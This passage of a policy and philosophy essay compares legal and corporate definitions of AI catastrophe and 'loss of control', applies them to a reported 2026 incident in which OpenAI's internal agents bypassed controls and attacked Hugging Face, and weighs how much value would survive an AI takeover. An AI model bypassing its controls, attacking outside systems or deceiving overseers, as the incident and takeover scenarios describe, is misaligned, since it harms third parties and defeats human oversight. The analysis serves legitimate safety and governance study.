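The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of *SB 53* (2025) describes the narrower definitions as a response to opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

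The vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties than the later law, which mostly requires companies to explain what they are doing. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to keep the ability to shut it down, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

### New York and Illinois

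New York's original RAISE Act defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a test that is harder to meet than California's "foreseeable and material risk". But the original act, like SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

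The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the exclusions, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

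Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork. The three states now define catastrophe the same way but impose different duties. California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, and the other two states give them 72 hours. Only Illinois requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028. All three laws let a developer meet its reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if state officials have approved one.

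### Company policies and the European Union

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, this threshold is about 40 times California's in number of people and 200 times in dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would get the attention they deserve, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

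The figures also imply very different trade-offs between people and property. In California's law, 50 casualties correspond to $1 billion, or $20 million each. The July 2025 draft implied $10 million each, and OpenAI's figures imply roughly $100 million. Nobody seems to have chosen these ratios deliberately, which is a reason not to treat any of the thresholds as a judgment about how to value people relative to property.

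OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's policy also covers capabilities that could help a model "undermine human control", according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

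State laws have begun to influence company documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to explain how its practices fit California's law. The new framework's definition of "systemic risk" begins with "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which closely follows the statute. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

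The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. The term covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models if those risks significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the models. Harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole can qualify.

| Text | People | Money | Main further conditions |
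|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability |
| New York RAISE Act, original | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons or autonomous conduct; harm a probable consequence |
| California, New York and Illinois, final laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident of a listed kind |
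| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Plausible, measurable, novel, and immediate or irreversible |
| EU AI Act | No figure | No figure | Significant impact on the EU market; able to spread at scale |

The European definition can include harms that the American ones leave out, but companies find it harder to know in advance what counts as "significant". The EU therefore uses a code of practice to set out what developers should test for, which can narrow a broad definition. Fortune (2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft code that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

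### Four meanings of "loss of control"

Official documents disagree about how bad a "loss of control" must be. Stix and colleagues compare several definitions, including these four:

- The EU's code of practice refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".
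- The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by an international group of experts, uses nearly the same words but applies them to "advanced AI systems such as AGI".
- A 2025 bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists seven kinds of behaviour, from breaking the operators' rules to resisting shutdown, and any one of them is enough.

The definitions in the code of practice and the bill would both cover a loss of control that lasts only a few hours. The Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus would exclude an event that engineers could easily reverse, but their phrase "no clear path" could still include a situation that people eventually escape after enormous losses.

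The bill sets the lowest threshold. Its list of scenarios includes a system behaving contrary to its instructions, so on a literal reading a chatbot that answers in French when asked for English would qualify. The last item is unpredictable behaviour that is "harmful to humanity". A court might apply that phrase to the whole list, but grammatically it modifies only the last item. The bill would have the Department of Energy assess how likely such scenarios are, although on the literal reading they happen every day.

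The definitions also differ on how capable the system must be. The code applies to general-purpose models that companies already sell. The Singapore Consensus refers to something closer to human-level AI, and Stix and colleagues found other writers who reserve the term "loss of control" for superintelligence. Under that last definition, nothing that happens before superintelligence exists can count as a loss of control, however alarming it is.

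Future 4 falls outside all four definitions. The machines obey the rulers, so they are under someone's control, and only the people they oppress have lost the ability to direct them. By contrast, a model secretly loyal to an insider would deceive its other operators, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers, and evade its users' control, which California's definition covers.

California's law mentions "loss of control" in its list of incidents that companies must report, but does not define the phrase. Usage in other industries varies too widely to help a judge much. Stix and colleagues found that the phrase can refer to a skidding car, an aircraft off its flight path or unauthorised access to personal data.

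### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues propose replacing the single term "loss of control" with three degrees. A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

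The degree depends on severity and persistence. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how difficult it is to stop the harm, which includes stopping both the AI and whatever it has started. If an AI released a pathogen, for instance, switching off the computer would not end the epidemic.

To see how writers use the idea in practice, Stix and colleagues read 130 works on AI risk. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of the four definitions above, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost in dollars. They placed these 12 on a scale from 0 to 100:

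position = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(550 trillion)

An event's score rises by about 7 points with each tenfold increase in cost. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion and scores 71, while extinction scores 100.

Stix and colleagues set the threshold between a deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, so a much lower threshold would have had the same official basis.

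Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Because none fell below $1.4 billion, Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" should not refer to smaller events, including any that had happened by 2025. They also argue from this that the EU code cannot use the term for every failure to direct a model reliably, although its wording allows that reading. Their better argument is that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant effect on the EU market. The scenarios are weak evidence, since people who write about future AI have little reason to describe an accident that costs $50,000.

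A more serious problem with the scale is that it uses the same dollar estimate for both axes, because Stix and colleagues could not measure persistence separately. An event that costs little but is permanent therefore has no place on the graph. Future 3 is such an event, because humans have lost control for good but live comfortably, and their economy might be larger than today's. The report excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain, yet it describes its upper boundary as the point where humanity absolutely loses control over its future, which describes Future 3 well.

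Even with this gap, the three degrees are useful. An official who hears that a company has "lost control" of a model can ask which degree the speaker means, since the phrase can cover anything from a deleted database to human extinction.

### A test case: the Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. The agents bypassed OpenAI's controls and coordinated their actions, and the company called the result "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers and moved to contain them.

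No deaths or injuries have come to light. The verdicts below also assume that the damage stayed well under a billion dollars.

| Definition | Does the incident qualify? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| The harm in California's "catastrophic risk" | No | The conduct fits, but the harm is too small |
| California's "critical safety incident" | Possibly | Depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and what that showed about future risk |
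| The same term in the July 2025 draft | Yes, if the attack damaged anyone's money or property | The draft did not require death or injury |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | No | Far below thousands of casualties |
| Loss of control, EU code | Yes, on a literal reading | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
| Loss of control, Safety Report and Singapore Consensus | No | OpenAI regained control |
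| Loss of control, Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents went beyond their intended scope |
| Apollo Research's scale | Deviation | Cost below $1.4 billion |

The New York and Illinois laws use California's definition but had not taken effect in July 2026.

Whether this incident had to be reported is least clear under California's law. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the incident does not qualify on that ground. A developer must also report a model that uses deception to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so lawyers could dispute whether this was such a test. The question would have been simpler under the July 2025 draft, which required developers to report a loss of control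 that damaged property.

The incident still matters under California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers what could happen as well as what has happened. Before July, a company might have argued that nobody could foresee its agents attacking an outside organisation without instructions, but that argument is now much weaker. A similar attack on a hospital network or a payment system could plausibly cause 51 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, so companies that run such agents have more reason to treat the risk as foreseeable.

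Apollo's scale gives the strangest result. Stix and colleagues' examples of deviations include an OpenAI agent that bought something without asking its user. A coordinated attack on another company also counts as a deviation because the damage fell below the threshold, even though OpenAI didn't discover the likely source until a week after the attack ended. The researchers warn that deviations can be early signs of something worse. But a scale based on the damage done cannot distinguish a trivial failure from a near miss, and that may be the most important distinction for safety.

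Definitions also affect what the public learns. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's agents had earlier taken over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew about this but did not disclose it, and later said it was not a security incident. On 16 September 2026, the company introduced its own rules for disclosing when its models behave in unintended ways. It acknowledged that the industry had no common standard for such reports, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

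### Harms without an incident

The state laws easily cover some of the seven example futures. Future 7 qualifies if a model gave expert help in making the pathogen. Future 1 qualifies if AI systems killed everyone without human oversight. No clause mentions extinction, but the definition includes it because the threshold of more than 50 deaths is a minimum.

A violent takeover leading to Future 3 would probably also qualify, but only because of the people it killed or the property it destroyed, not because of the permanent loss of self-government. Under the law, a takeover that killed 60 people would be the same kind of event as an attack by an unsupervised drone that killed as many.

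Gradual disempowerment falls outside the definition because it has no single incident and may involve no crime, deaths or property damage. Under the law, a worker who loses her wages to a machine has not lost property. The definition excludes Future 5 for the same reasons. Future 4 qualifies only if the rulers' AI helped with weapons of mass destruction or escaped someone's control in the process. AI systems that follow orders to arrest and spy on people under close human supervision meet none of the three conditions on conduct.

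Slow harm can fall below the threshold even when it kills many people. A thousand unrelated attacks that each killed 40 people would kill 40,000 in total, but none would reach the threshold.

OpenAI's criteria make it a little easier to count a permanent loss of human influence. Such a loss would be irreversible, so it would not have to be immediate. But it would have to be measurable and cause thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a peaceful transition might never do. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would stop assessing, before release, how well its models could persuade or manipulate people, a subject that bears directly on human influence.

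These gaps may last. California's Department of Technology must review each year the definitions that determine which models and developers the state's law covers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois are better placed to revisit their definitions of catastrophic risk, because officials there will recommend updates to the law as a whole.

### In defence of narrow definitions

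A law that covered every loss of human influence would also be dangerous. If a state could fine a company whenever its products reduced "meaningful human influence", officials would have to decide whether a news feed, a tutoring program or a campaign tool had done so, and they could easily favour products that helped their own side. A law based on casualty counts would give them much less discretion. People who fear Future 4 have a particular reason to value that limit.

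Laws that define catastrophe narrowly can also help with larger dangers. California requires big developers to assess the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company, which is the first step in many AI takeover scenarios. Precautions against a model that might kill more than 50 people would often work against one that might kill everyone. They help least with gradual disempowerment, where every model may be doing exactly what its users want.

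Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed its successor, and two more states adopted its definition within a year. Supporters can also cite this as evidence that a narrow definition of harm is politically viable, but it is better evidence for light duties, because the main changes after the veto concerned what companies had to do.

The defence is strongest for penalties, because a company should know what conduct could lead to a fine and a court needs a clear standard it can apply. Governments do not need the same precision to collect information. They could keep the threshold of 50 people for enforcement and still ask every year how much of a ministry's work its staff could do without its AI systems.

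## How much value a misaligned AI's future would keep

Laws that define catastrophe by deaths and property damage leave out what AI systems would do with the world after taking it over. Even a takeover that killed nobody would be about as bad as extinction if the systems then did nothing worthwhile with the world. Far less would be lost if they built a civilisation nearly as good as the one humans would have built.

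One number can express most of this disagreement. Let v be the share of the expected value of a human-controlled future that would survive a takeover, and p the probability of a takeover. Then

expected loss = p × (1 − v)

A 20% risk of takeover reduces the future's expected value by 20% if v is 0, and by 10% if v is 0.5. If the AI systems would do better than humans, v is above 1 and the risk raises the expected value. If they would fill space with suffering, v is negative. In a version of future 6 with a v of −2, the same 20% risk would reduce the expected value by 60%.

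Since nobody knows which AI would take over, v is an average across the possible AIs. A v of 0.25 could mean that any AI would produce a quarter as much value as humans would, or that one in four would produce as much as humans and the rest nothing.

### The case for almost nothing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals shaping it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He reasoned that people care about many things at once, and that losing just one of them could ruin the rest. For example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it indefinitely.

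Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* adds that a short description of a goal would not be enough, because an AI that had to act well without learning more from people would need a great deal of information about what they want. The futures that people would value are also a tiny part of all possible ones, so an AI with arbitrary goals is very unlikely to aim at one by luck. Bostrom's example of a rich civilisation with no conscious inhabitants shows that much could go right without producing anything of value.

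The obvious objection is that this view is parochial, because a galaxy of strange beings might find great value in goals of their own. Yudkowsky would not object to such a galaxy. He thinks a successful future would be one that people today could not understand, while a failed one would be dull and empty.

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. He points out that the theoretical arguments for this could also apply to differences between humans, in which case a future run by other people might be nearly worthless by your standards too. That would not make v small, because v compares the AI's future with the one humans would actually produce.

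How much value survives also depends on the kind of error in the AI's goals. *On the fragility of values* describes an AI that maximises the sum of human values and some unrelated goal. If such an AI can improve the world by human standards while giving up little of the other goal, it will do so, and the world will be good. An extra goal therefore does much less harm than a missing one. Yudkowsky's argument applies most strongly to an AI with a faulty version of human values, and less strongly to one with all of them plus some unrelated goals.

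### Christiano's "good successors"

Paul Christiano asked in a 2018 essay when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable, a question that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* revisited in 2023. Pressed for a number, Christiano guessed that the AI's own flourishing would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align it. He added that with more thought he might lower this to 0% or raise it above 90%.

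Paul Christiano does not think people should be happy with whatever their AI descendants choose to do. He thinks the intuition that they should comes from comparing AI to children, and that comparing it to corporations is just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe pursuing some strange version of profit. He also separates whether an AI can suffer, which determines how people should treat it, from whether it wants good things, which matters far more for the long-run future. He worries that people will confuse the two because developers will be able to make machines that seem lovable.

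Christiano calls an AI a good successor if handing it the world would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned future is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so the future under a good successor must have a value, v, above 0.9. He thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors.

His reason is a version of the golden rule. He would hesitate to harm the people of another star system for the same reasons he would hesitate to harm another country, and an unaligned AI might be in a similar position to those aliens. To make the cases as similar as possible, he imagines building an AI by simulating the evolution of life on an Earth-like planet and giving control to whatever civilisation emerges. If every civilisation did this, they would swap worlds, which seems better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction.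 Selfish civilisations could exploit the scheme by accepting a new world without giving up the old one, so the simulators would first test whether their creations were willing to do the same for others. Since people can't rule out being inside such a test, even a self-interested civilisation has some reason to be generous.

Christiano calls the scheme implausible as a way to build AI, and the argument "completely insane". The argument makes it harder to insist that only human descendants could use the universe well. But it has little bearing on a system trained on text and rewarded for finishing tasks, which hasn't evolved under conditions like ours. Even if an unaligned AI would be a good successor, he would prefer an aligned one, because people who stay in charge can think for longer and still hand over control later.

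### Barnett's doubts about humans

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) argues that v might be close to 1 or higher for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total well-being, regardless of whose it is. One part of his argument is about machines and the other is about people.

He expects machines to be conscious because consciousness does not seem rare. Many people think octopuses have it, yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, it may arise in sophisticated minds generally. An AI that wanted paperclips might then feel satisfaction in making them, as a person might in owning a luxury watch. Its wants would probably be less strange than that, because developers train AI largely on human writing, which is full of human ideas about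 what matters.

Humans aren't especially devoted to the general good, and few are total utilitarians. They create other conscious beings mostly for some further purpose, such as food, and they would rather leave wild habitats alone than fill them with happy minds. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. He had already argued, in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* (2023), that an AI that does what people want doesn't necessarily do what is right.

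The second part is stronger because it requires only a sober view of what people do with power, not optimism about machines. The first part has a gap. Barnett compares unaligned AI to employees, who don't share their employer's exact preferences but are docile and fit into the surrounding culture. Systems like that are not the obvious candidates to take over. The v in the formula should be the value for the systems that do take over, and they may be much worse than average.

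### Trade among powerful agents

An AI that cares nothing for human values might still leave room for them if it has to deal with others, just as people with different ideals could divide up the galaxies. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thinks that people who wanted computing power to do good could buy most of it with 10% of all wealth if everyone else competed for land on Earth or the best-looking stars. Greenblatt sees this as a reason for hope about human control, but the same could happen among AI systems. If a tenth of them cared about the welfare of others and the rest were easily satisfied, the share of value kept, v, could be well above 0.1.

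As with people, this fails if everyone wants the same resources. It also fails if a single AI rules everything, because that AI has nobody to bargain with. Humans might instead make a deal before they lose control. If value rises in proportion to resources, a treaty that reliably left humans a tenth of the reachable galaxies would put v at about 0.1 or more, unless the AI systems made the rest actively bad.

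Future 3 leaves humans only the Earth. If value is proportional to resources, the Earth adds almost nothing to v. But if a billion years of good lives on one planet would have 80% of the value that a human-controlled future could have, v is 0.8 before counting what the AI systems do elsewhere.

### The estimates

Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to eliminate a high fraction of future value. In an exchange with Barnett, he estimated that 10–30% of the value under human control would remain, compared with 50–90% after a takeover by aliens. His estimate is higher for aliens because they would be in roughly our position, as evolved beings who had to learn to live together, and because he gives less weight to those of his own values that depend on accidents of human evolution. He thinks these considerations apply less well to AI.

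His lower figure also depends on how AI systems come to have their goals. He estimates that reading a large model's training text at one token (a word or piece of a word) per second would take about three million years. He imagines a system with the equivalent of 100 million years of such training, much of it on poor text. Its developers then select for results, which favours versions that trick their overseers and ruthlessly pursue reward. He expects something somewhat better in practice, but a successful takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to give the system the values they wanted.

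Barnett found it bizarre to trust aliens more than machines trained on human culture. He noted that evolution rewards deceit too, and that few people would answer truthfully if asked what they would do as world dictator.

Yet Barnett's own figure was about as low as Greenblatt's. Counting aligned AI built tomorrow as 100%, he gave 15% to unaligned AI built tomorrow, 50% to aligned AI built in a hundred years and 25% to unaligned AI built then. He chose these values because he is not only a total utilitarian but also cares about people now alive, their communities and their present values, most of which will be gone in a century. His v is 0.15 for AI built tomorrow and 0.5 (25 ÷ 50) for AI built in a hundred years.

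| Estimate | v | Cost of a 20% risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Near 0 | About 20% |
| Barnett, on all his values, AI built tomorrow | 0.15 | 17% |
| Greenblatt | 0.1–0.3 | 14–18% |
| Christiano | About 0.25 | 15% |
| Barnett, on total utilitarianism alone | Plausibly about 1 | About 0 |

These numbers are too tentative to rely on. Barnett said he had not thought much about his number. Greenblatt had spent perhaps a day on the question, and guessed that all the people he would defer to had spent less than three working years on it in total.

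### Experience and deliberate goodness

If the AI systems and everything they build feel nothing, as in future 1, v is 0 on any view that values only experience. But consciousness alone does not make v high. Greenblatt expects nearly all the value in any future to come from people or machines trying to create it, and very little from feelings that happen to accompany economic activity.

Suppose each unit of resources devoted to creating the best possible lives yields 100 units of value, and every other unit of resources yields 1. Humans who devote a tenth of their resources to such lives average 10.9. A conscious AI civilisation that devotes nothing to them averages 1, so v is 1/10.9, or about 0.09. If it devoted a twentieth, it would average 5.95, and v would be about 0.55. In this model, whether the AI systems care about creating good lives matters far more than whether the rest of their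 civilisation is conscious.

Barnett replies that selfish happiness counts as much as any other, so an AI that gave itself an intensely good experience would add as much value as one that gave the same experience to somebody else. Greenblatt answers that selfish beings have no reason to multiply, so there would be too few of them to matter much. But the same objection applies to humans, since ten billion very rich people would also be few by cosmic standards.

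An AI that meant well might not keep much of the value either. Greenblatt thinks two civilisations that both tried to create good experiences could easily differ a hundredfold in how much good they got from the same computing power, because they would disagree about which experiences are best. An AI that pursued the wrong idea of happiness could therefore produce a future with a v of 0.01.

### Whose values, and compared with what

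Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered Barnett's essay with a toy model. Suppose a million sets of values are consistent with human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including Shah's own. An aligned AI gives each of the thousand equal weight, so Shah's values get a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, so the expected weight of Shah's values is 1/1,000,000. Judged by his values, the unaligned AI's future is worth a thousandth as much as the aligned AI's, so v is 0.001.

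If the AI also ends up with a thousand sets, v in this model is the chance that Shah's is among them. That chance would be 0.001 if the draw were random, or 0.5 if training on human writing made it even. The model does not settle the main dispute, which is how closely an AI's values would resemble those of the people who built it.

Barnett objected that values also change with each new human generation. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, so a utilitarian who fears random changes in values should fear them in future humans too. Shah accepted some of this, but he expects to have far more in common with future humans than with an AI. He also doubts that AIs would have the features that led some people to utilitarianism, such as empathy and the capacity for pleasure and pain. In a brain, learning and acting happen together, and pain may exist to connect them. AI training usually relies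 on a separate process to adjust the system, and the system never receives the reward as something it could feel.

Someone who judges the future by human preferences, or by their own, will usually arrive at a low v. An impartial judge has less reason to, but impartiality alone doesn't make v high, since an impartial utilitarian would also find a world of unfeeling machines worthless.

The ratio v is the value of the AI's future divided by the value of the human alternative, so it depends equally on both. Suppose an AI would achieve 2% of the value of the best feasible future. If humans would achieve 80%, v is 0.025. If they would achieve only the 5–10% that MacAskill expects, v is between 0.2 and 0.4, even though the AI's future is no better.

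The comparison also depends on which humans would be in control. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares an AI that seizes power with a person who does, as in future 4. Developers can try to keep dishonesty and cruelty out of an AI's training, whereas evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded both in people. But an AI that took over might have values so alien that it would do nothing worthwhile, which is less likely for a human, according to the essay.

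It also qualifies Greenblatt's point about what a takeover would reveal. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on its respect for law, property and human oversight, and only partly on its long-term goals, since more power makes almost any ambitious goal easier to reach. A takeover would clearly show that the AI lacked this respect, but it would be weaker evidence that its goals were worthless.

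### Evidence from present models

Current language models can discuss fairness, suffering and friendship, so training on human writing passes on human moral concepts. This counts against the idea that an AI would not know what people value. Barnett goes further and guesses that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average person. But a system can understand a value without being motivated by it.

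Kind behaviour is hard to interpret, because developers select for it. A model that cared about people and one that had only learned that kindness earns approval would give much the same answers in testing. Unkind behaviour is more informative, but often about how well developers control a model rather than what it values. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that OpenAI had failed to keep them within limits, but it didn't show what they would do with a galaxy's resources.

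AI systems also don't need human-like motives to behave well today. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares them to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for real use even though small changes to a picture can fool them in ways that would never fool a person. The comparison is encouraging for everyday safety but less so for v, which depends on what a system would do without constraints, far outside any situation that anyone has tested.

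Experience is even harder to investigate. A model trained on millions of human descriptions of pain can produce another one whether or not it feels anything, so its reports are very little evidence that it does.

A more useful experiment would have separately trained models reflect at length on moral questions, then check whether their conclusions agree with each other and with those of people who have done the same. Greenblatt's low estimate relies partly on his expectation that thoughtful humans would largely converge with him and AI systems would not. Strong agreement would be a reason to raise v, though a model that knew its developers would read the results might reach whatever conclusions they wanted.

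## Harm to people alive today or loss of future value

Estimates of how much value would survive an AI takeover are mostly about minds that do not exist yet. Many people would first consider the roughly eight billion people alive now, who could die or lose their freedom.

On a **person-affecting view**, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible because it kills everyone, but it does not harm the people who would have been born later, since they never exist. On an **impersonal view**, the loss of the good lives they would have had also counts, and there might be enough of those lives for their loss to outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive.

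### Astronomical numbers

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars, that a civilisation could use each star to run 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10<sup>17</sup>. The supercluster would then have room for

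10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10<sup>38</sup> lives. For readers who doubt that programs can be people, Bostrom also gave a figure for biological humans. With ten billion around each star, each second of delay still costs more than ten trillion lives.

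Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, although this argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should therefore accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

Later longtermists, who give special weight to the long-run future, have kept the core of this argument. Shulman and Thornley summarise the best-known version in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*: the expected future population is enormous, future lives will be good on average, and it is better for more good lives to be lived.

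The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, but disputes estimates of how many there will be. In 2013, Bostrom arrived at a figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives on Earth by assuming that humanity lasts a billion years. If the risk of extinction stayed at even 0.1% per century, humanity could expect to last only about 1,000 centuries. At a billion lives per century, that is 10<sup>12</sup> lives, a ten-thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

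In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad argues that a higher risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it. If each century has value v and extinction risk r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v when r is 20%. Removing this century's risk raises it to 5v. The gain is v whatever the value of r, because the later risks remain.

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will later fall almost to zero. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for this. AI could be a reason to believe it, since an aligned superintelligence might prevent most other disasters. But the astronomical numbers then depend on a disputed forecast about AI as well as a moral view.

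### Who could object to extinction?

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She is a contractualist, so she thinks, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She argues that, on this view, only the last two reasons count.

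By this test, the extinction Yudkowsky and Soares predict would wrong eight billion people. The superintelligence in Torres's example, which persuades everyone not to have children, would wrong people only if it caused them distress.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object to her assumptions about merely possible people. Most people are glad to have been born, and it is natural to say that life has been good for them, even though they would not have been worse off if they had never existed. That is some reason to care about future lives, but it doesn't show that an unborn person's claim is as strong as a living person's.

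Future 4 is also a problem for a strict person-affecting view. As in Shiller's example of a hotter climate, the coup changes which people are later born, so it does not make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If someone born 500 years later has a life just worth living, then on the strict view the coup has not harmed her. Only the first generations would then count as victims of a tyranny that lasts forever, which is hard to accept.

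The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a different reason for living people to care about the future. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile. Neither scenario shortens the reader's own life, yet he thinks most people would be horrified and lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in starting work that would take decades. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the existence of future people matters more to us than our own survival.

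Scheffler's argument identifies a further harm that extinction would do to living people, the loss of purpose, but the total harm to them still can't exceed what eight billion people have to lose. This added harm also depends partly on people knowing what is coming, since nobody would live through the loss of purpose if everyone died without warning.

### The ranking of futures 3 and 7

In Future 7, a billion people die. If they lose an average of 40 years each, that is 40 billion years of life. In Future 3, people alive today might lose very few years of life, provided the takeover itself killed few of them, and many of them could end up richer. They would lose their freedom and security, but many people would prefer that to a one-in-eight chance of dying.

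The ranking is reversed when the futures are compared by how much long-run value they destroy. If civilisation had a 95% chance of recovering from the pandemic in future 7, the pandemic would destroy about 5% of the future's expected value. Future 3 would destroy nearly all of it if value rises in proportion to resources and the AI systems do nothing worthwhile with the resources they control. By this measure, future 3 would then be about 20 times as bad as future 7.

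Future 5 might not harm anyone alive today. If a free society settles for too little two hundred years from now, that outcome is not bad under a person-affecting view that counts only existing people.

### What waiting costs

If advanced AI could cure disease and ageing, every year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian should balance the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age before the cures arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out what that balance implies, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it.

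He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Suppose the only choice is between launching it today, with a probability x that it kills everyone, and never building it. Launching gives people more years on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

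Waiting may also make the launch safer. Suppose the risk is 50% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year, to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

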